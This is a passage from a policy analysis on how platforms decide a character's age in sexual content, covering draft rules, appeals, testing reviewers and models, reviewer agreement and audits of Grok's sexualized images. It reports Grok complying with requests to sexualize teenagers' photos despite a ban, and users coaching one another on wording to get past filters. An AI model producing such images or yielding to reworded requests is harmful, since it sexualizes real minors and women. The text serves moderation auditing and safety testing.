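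JanitorAI withholds detailed reasons for its removals, and its glossary says that the company has no obligation to debate interpretations and that labels are not open to "semantic dispute". There are some good arguments for this policy. Detailed reasons take staff time to write, and people who want prohibited content can use them to learn which detail to change next. Detailed reasons also encourage disputes over wording that ignore the content itself.

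Keeping the reason for a removal secret mainly harms creators who have made an honest mistake. Suppose a profile contains eight details that might have caused a removal, and only one of them did. A creator who changes them one at a time will need four or five attempts on average to find it. JanitorAI considers the frequency of violations when it restricts or closes accounts, so each attempt carries a risk. An evader with several accounts can run the same search at much less risk, which weakens the case for secrecy.

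Withholding reasons also makes the company's errors harder to find. If moderators start treating every mention of a mother as evidence of supervision, creators who see only "Minor Content" can't tell that they share a problem. They would soon complain if they saw the reason.

When a company blocks a work, it can tell the user which scene or picture was the problem and whether the stated age, the appearance or the context decided the case, without disclosing how its detection programs work or what score the content received. It can give less detail to a user who keeps submitting slight variations of the same blocked content, and none to a user whose work plainly depicts a child, because that user has no legitimate revision to make.

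### Precedents

Past decisions constrain later ones only if reviewers know the reasons for them. For example, a precedent might record only "stated age 18, childlike speech and clothing in sexual scenes, blocked". The reason could be that conduct outweighs a stated age, that the company forbids roleplay of this kind, or that 18 is too close to the limit. A reviewer judging a 30-year-old character who once behaves childishly would get a different answer from each reading.

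A useful precedent therefore includes the deciding reason and at least one change that would have altered the result. For the character in a secondary school, the reason might be that the content failed because the story gave the character no role. The change might be to depict the character as a teacher throughout, in which case the character would have gone on to the appearance test. A list of attributes is enough, so a company does not need to circulate the content itself and has good reason not to.

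Precedents can also lead reviewers away from the rule. If they decide each new case by its similarity to the last one, small differences can add up until the company is blocking content that nobody would have blocked under the original rule. Reviewers should check borderline decisions against the question in the rule as well as the nearest example.

### Appeals

People convicted in the New South Wales Local Court have a right of appeal to the District Court. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Appeals to the District Court Against Local Court Convictions in NSW* describes a theft case in which the appeal judge reviewed the evidence, found that palm prints on movable objects left room for an innocent explanation, and quashed the conviction. An appeal on a platform should likewise reconsider the content, because checking only whether the moderator followed the procedure will leave most errors of judgment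 in place.

An appeal should also go to someone who did not make the original decision. Cunneen argued that officers who had arrested Mastrosa, searched her home and interviewed her would find it hard to concede a reasonable doubt. She was defending a client, but her point applies to any moderator who has already closed an account. JanitorAI states that its moderation decisions are final, which gives the creator no assurance that a second person will review the case.

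People appeal when a service blocks their work, but almost never when the service wrongly allows it. A company that adjusts its rule only in response to successful appeals will therefore gradually make the rule more lenient.

A company that keeps a blocked picture for later review may also be holding an image that is illegal to possess. The UK Act provides a defence for anyone with a legitimate reason for having the image. According to the explanatory notes, this covers people whose legitimate business requires it. Other countries may be stricter, so a company needs legal advice on storage and access before it promises an appeal.

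An appeal can also change the penalty without changing the decision about the content. Under the version of Canadian law reproduced in the Alberta Law Review's *R. v. Sharpe*, some defendants could rely on a mistaken belief that a person was an adult only if they had taken all reasonable steps to find out the person's age and to ensure that the material did not depict an adult as under 18. A platform could adopt a milder rule that removes the content but lets creators keep their accounts if they followed the published guidance and still made a mistake.

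### Draft wording

For a service that allows some sexual content about adults, the rule for the remaining cases could read:

1. If the other tests leave a character's age unclear, the reviewer asks whether a reasonable adult reader or viewer would take the character to be under 18. What the creator or user intended does not matter.
2. The reviewer answers this for each sexual scene or picture. Facts from elsewhere in the work count if the scene is consistent with them. The length of the scene does not matter.
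3. A stated adult age within the work is one piece of evidence, and repeating it adds no weight. Disclaimers, content warnings and attestations do not count.
4. If the signs are mixed, the predominant impression decides.
5. A sexual scene may not present a character as a child, even if the character is an adult who is pretending. The company records this as a prohibited theme.
6. If the reviewer cannot form a clear impression, the company blocks the sexual content, records the age as unclear and allows a revision. The reviewer applies every test again to the revised work.
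7. The decision identifies the scene or picture and the kind of evidence that decided it. A different reviewer considers any appeal.

Clause 6 settles the case of the character with a declared age of 25, a youthful appearance and a secondary-school setting. If the story never gives the character a role and reviewers can't form a clear impression, the company blocks the sexual content. The writer can revise the story to depict the character as a teacher throughout, which gives reviewers a fact to use when they apply the tests. If there is also a picture that half the viewers take for 17, the writer will also need to replace it with a picture of someone who looks older.

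## Testing the rule and watching how people adapt to it

A company can publish a ranked list of tests while its reviewers still decide most cases by the stated age. Only their decisions show which criterion they use, so the company can check by giving its reviewers, or its model, several versions of the same case that differ in one detail.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A test case can be a short record with no story or picture, such as "stated age 25, clearly adult appearance, secondary school, teacher". The table below starts from that record and changes one attribute in each row. The second column shows the outcome under the five-step order for combining the tests, and the third shows invented results from a model.

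| Change to the record | Result under the five-step order | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Adult | Adult |
| Stated age 15 | Minor | Minor |
| No stated age | Adult | Unclear |
| Face and body clearly under 18 | Minor | Adult |
| Pupil instead of teacher | Minor | Adult |
| No role given | Unclear | Adult |

The model's decision changes only when the stated age changes, so it bases the decision on the stated age. A company that tested only the first two records would have found no problem.

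A model may also give different answers to the same record from one run to the next, and the company has to know how often that happens. Suppose the company runs 100 records twice without changing anything, and 4 decisions differ. If removing the stated age then changes 38 decisions and removing the school changes 6, the stated age clearly matters, but the school's effect could be chance.

The starting records should include characters close to the age limit. If every sign points to a character of 40, removing one will change nothing, even if reviewers normally give it a lot of weight. Some signs also matter only in combination with others. A reviewer may ignore a stated age of 25 when the face looks 12 but rely on it when the face looks 17. With three options for stated age (15, 25 or none), three appearances and four roles, there are only 36 combinations, so a company can test them all.

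The test should also vary attributes that ought not to affect the decision, such as a character's name, ethnicity or disability. If changing one of them alters the decision, the reviewer is treating that attribute as a sign of age.

Pictures are harder to vary one attribute at a time, because an image generator asked for an older face may change the clothes and pose as well, so someone has to check each pair for other differences. The caption should be a separate attribute, because under a new UK offence the same picture could be legal with one caption and illegal with another. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the offence, which was not yet in force when the Act passed. It covers realistic pornographic images in which someone appears to be, or to be pretending to be, under 16. A reasonable person judges this from the image and "any sound or information associated with the image".

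### What a tester may lawfully create

The most realistic test of a generator would be to try to make it produce the prohibited content, which security researchers call red-teaming. But if the attempt succeeds, the tester may have committed the crime the safeguard was meant to prevent. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce CSAM, or exposed them to serious legal risk for doing so. As a result, developers could not tell when a safeguard had failed.

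The US has the same problem. Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that no federal law protected testers, and that an exception in Arkansas law gave no protection against federal charges. An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, told her that having to wait for feedback from partners authorized to store the material slowed his team's work.

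DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, supported immunity for good-faith testing and wanted it to cover outside auditors too. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) called for similar protection, including for tests involving images. Congress does not appear to have acted. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated on 3 August, shows only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent.

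Offenders might pose as testers to gain such immunity. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who favours a narrow exemption, suggested to Mithani that it could cover only a particular company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also independent researchers, who are the most likely to publish embarrassing results.

The UK has gone further than the US. The Act's sections on testing came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only allow a minister to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve. A tester then needs the minister's authorization, which may come with conditions, fees, and fines for breaking the conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. A company should not begin testing until it holds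 an authorization, which won't protect it in other countries.

The Act's definition of testing may also be too narrow for some of the work a company wants to do. It covers finding out whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. Checking whether moderators correctly classify pictures users upload doesn't obviously fit either purpose.

Without an authorization, a company can test most of the parts separately:

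- Attribute-only records test how reviewers rank conflicting evidence.
- Ordinary, non-sexual pictures and stories test how old reviewers think a character is.
- Lawful sexual content about clearly adult characters tests whether they recognize sexual content.

Each substitute leaves part of the task untested. When a record describes a face as "clearly under 18", its writer has already made the judgment that reviewers disagree about most. Non-sexual pictures do test that judgment, but a model that recognizes a child in a classroom scene may still fail to do so in a sexual one.

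Thorn applies similar reasoning to what a model can generate. If a model can draw a child and can draw a nude adult, Thorn assumes that it can combine them, so nobody has to make the illegal picture to establish the risk. Removing one kind of training image may not be enough to prevent this. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model that could still draw a child wearing glasses after its developers had filtered out about 94 per cent of the training images of children. Testing the two abilities separately can therefore show more easily that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

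Written tests may also be unlawful, since a New South Wales court convicted Lauren Mastrosa for text alone. A tester can instead ask a model to judge ages in harmless stories, such as whether a character in a restaurant is old enough to order wine. The model may be less careful when the stakes are low, so bad results are weaker evidence than good ones of how it would judge age when the stakes are high.

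### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 200 cases. They agree that 60 characters are minors and 90 are adults. They disagree about the other 50, and each calls 25 of those characters minors. They agree on 150 cases, or 75 per cent.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each reviewer found 85 minors and 115 adults. If they had assigned those findings at random, they would have agreed in (85/200)² + (115/200)² = 51.1 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the agreement achieved beyond chance with the most that was possible:

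κ = (0.75 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) ≈ 0.49

The reviewers therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A creator may care more about how often a second reviewer would also class their character as a minor. In these cases, when one reviewer classed a character as a minor, the other agreed 60 times out of 85 (71 per cent), so nearly three in ten of those findings would have gone the other way with a different reviewer.

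Kappa doesn't show whether one reviewer is consistently stricter than the other. If one reviewer had called 45 of the 50 disputed characters minors and the other only 5, they would still agree in 75 per cent of cases, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.51. The company could correct such a difference in strictness with training, so it should look at the direction of the disagreements as well as the score.

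Easy cases also improve the figures. Adding 1,800 characters whom both reviewers class as adults raises agreement to 97.5 per cent and kappa to 0.69, although the reviewers are no better at the difficult cases. A company should report difficult cases separately and be wary of a supplier that quotes a single figure for all its traffic.

The reasons for disagreements are more useful than either number. If reviewers record which attribute decided each case, the company might find that 30 of the 50 disputes were about a face, 15 about a missing role and 5 about which sign should prevail. Clearer wording can fix the last 5, and asking writers for revisions can settle many of the 15. Clearer wording will resolve few of the 30, because people see faces differently.

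High agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Two reviewers who always follow the stated age will agree perfectly and miss every minor with a false adult age. Kappa can't reveal this error because it measures only agreement, but tests that change a single attribute can.

### When a model applies the policy

Some companies give a model the written policy each time it makes a decision. They can test the policy in the same way as the records, by keeping the cases fixed and changing one clause. If a company deletes the clause that ranks a pupil's role above a stated adult age, decisions about pupils with a stated age of 25 should change and the rest should stay the same. If no decisions change, the model is probably relying on what it learned in training instead of the clause. This method would also show what difference xAI's line about "teenage" made.

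A written ban can fail. X, the social network where Grok answers users in public, bans CSAM, including computer-generated CSAM, and xAI's published instructions for Grok did the same. Yet *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) documented Grok complying with requests to sexualize photographs of teenagers. These cases don't show why the ban failed. Grok may have misjudged the teenagers' ages, treated revealing clothes as non-sexual, or not considered age at all. Some of the images may also have fallen outside the ban, since DiResta and Szóka doubt that swimwear pictures of a 14-year-old actress legally count as CSAM. Each problem needs a different fix, and a single-attribute test could have distinguished them before release.

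OpenAI recommends that companies use "audited AI systems" to find possible exploitation, with people reviewing cases before the company reports them. The recommendation doesn't specify what the audit should measure. At a minimum, the audit should show which attributes change the system's decisions and how often those decisions contradict each other. Counting votes from several models is a poor substitute, because Kohli's nine judges shared so many errors.

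### The audits of Grok's images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to alter photographs of real women and children. Two organizations measured the results. One was AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms, where Bouchaud worked. The other was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online hate and disinformation. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* both reported the CCDH's findings.

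| | AI Forensics | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 20,000, collected without filtering by content | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Judge of age | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then a manual check of the images it flagged | "AI-assisted analysis" |
| Main figure for minors | 2% showed people who appeared 18 or younger | 0.5% were sexualized images of likely children |

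The two percentages measure different things. AI Forensics' 2 per cent, about 400 images, includes people in any clothing. Bouchaud examined those images by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly swimwear or transparent clothes. Those 30 images are 0.15 per cent of the sample, which is the figure to compare with CCDH's 0.5 per cent, or 101 images.

CCDH's rate is still more than three times as high. Its sample included the first week of January, after Elon Musk's posts on 31 December had caused a surge in requests, while AI Forensics' sample ended on 1 January. CCDH also defined sexual images more broadly, counting sexual positions as well as revealing clothing. The two organizations may have distinguished children from young adults differently. Conger and colleagues describe how CCDH decided that an image was sexual, but not how it judged age.

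AI Forensics' age limit also changed between publications. Bouchaud counted people who appeared to be "18 years old or younger", which includes some adults. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from later that month, describes the same 2 per cent as "appearing under 18". If many of Gemini's estimates were exactly 18, the two definitions would produce noticeably different counts. Anyone auditing a rule with a limit of 18 should publish the number of estimates at each age from about 15 to 21, so that readers can see how much the result depends on a single year.

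The manual check has a larger gap. Bouchaud examined the images that Gemini had judged to show people of 18 or younger, so he could find adults it had wrongly included but not minors it had judged to be older. There could be many such minors, because the median apparent age of the women was 22.5, which is no further from the limit than the usual error in estimating age from a face. About 8,600 of the images showed women in minimal attire. If 1 per cent of those women were minors whom Gemini had taken for adults, the audit missed 86 images, nearly three times as many as it found. Bouchaud also checked 100 images to confirm the figures for clothing and gender, but he does not report a similar check for age. Examining a few hundred of the unflagged images would have given some idea of the number missed.

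The 30 images are also not 30 independent failures. About 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images, and several of the examples Bouchaud describes came from replies to one post. A few busy threads could therefore greatly affect the count, which is one reason to report the number of separate incidents as well as images.

CCDH estimated that there were 23,338 sexualized images of likely children by multiplying its rate by an estimated total of 4.6 million images. That figure is too precise, because a random sample with 101 such images gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from chance alone, before allowing for any mistakes about age. The estimate still supports a total in the thousands, unless most of the 101 images actually showed adults.

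Most of the photographs showed real people, so the auditors could in principle have looked up their actual ages, which is impossible for invented characters. Neither organization did, and expecting them to at this scale would have been unreasonable.

AI Forensics also found that after X restricted the tool, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. It suggests that new safeguards explain the fall, which is likely. But X had also limited image generation to paying subscribers a few days earlier, and verified users had previously accounted for only 22 per cent of the images, so a different group of users may have been making different requests. AI Forensics could have separated the two effects by comparing verified users' requests before and after the change.

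Monitoring should also track what happens to the content after someone finds it. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 per cent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct URL.

### Signs that people are gaming the rule

The Grok audits are more informative about weak enforcement than about how people game rules. AI Forensics noted that users got the images with simple requests, without needing workarounds. Once a rule is enforced, people have a reason to adapt. The Guardian had already reported that users in a sample of about 500 posts were coaching one another on how to word requests.

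Every sign of gaming can also have an innocent explanation, so a company needs a way to check which is correct.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ages cluster at 18 and 19 | Many romances are about university students | Whether stated ages of 16 and 17 disappeared at the same time |
| Users change only an age or a role after a refusal | They mistyped it or left it out | Whether the rest of the content fits the new fact |
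| The same line of backstory appears in many profiles | Creators share a template | Whether the line has any effect on the story |
| A listed word becomes rare, but characters look as young as before | The service changed its tags or search terms | A sample of pictures, judged without their captions |
| The stated-age and appearance tests disagree more often | A new drawing style became popular | Results for each style separately |
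| Blocks fall in one product and rise in another | Users moved for other reasons | The rate per request in each product |

Clustering is the easiest sign to measure. Suppose that in the month before a rule takes effect, 300 of 10,000 new profiles state an age of 16 or 17 and 500 state 18. A month later the figures are 40 and 740. The younger ages have lost 260 profiles and 18 has gained 240, so it looks as though creators simply changed the number, though some may have made their characters older, as the company wanted. A reviewer can check by comparing old and new profiles with the ages hidden. If the new characters are just as childlike, the creators have gamed the rule.

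Repeated changes to a request are harder to interpret. OpenAI lists "repeated probing or iterative refinement" among the patterns that a company should detect, but a company that blocks unclear cases and allows revisions also invites honest users to revise their requests. The company can tell honest users from those probing the rule by checking whether they change the depiction or only the stated age.

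People may also move to whatever a new restriction doesn't cover. After X said it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in bikinis, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored such requests but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction didn't apply to Grok's own website and app, where users could still generate sexual content in private, so measurements taken only on X would have understated the problem.

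A fall in the number of blocks can therefore mean either that fewer people are trying or that more of them are succeeding. To find out which, the company has to look at the content it allows. If one in 1,000 allowed items depicts a minor, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5 per cent chance. Reviewers can find more missed cases by concentrating on sexual content with young-looking characters, but some of the sample should stay random, because people who game the rule will look for places nobody checks.

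When the figures change, the company also has to work out whether its users or its own system changed. Running the same attribute records every month helps. If decisions on those records stay the same while results from real traffic change, users are probably behaving differently. If decisions on the records change too, the cause may be an updated model or a new group of reviewers, and the company should check for these before it accuses anyone of gaming the rule.
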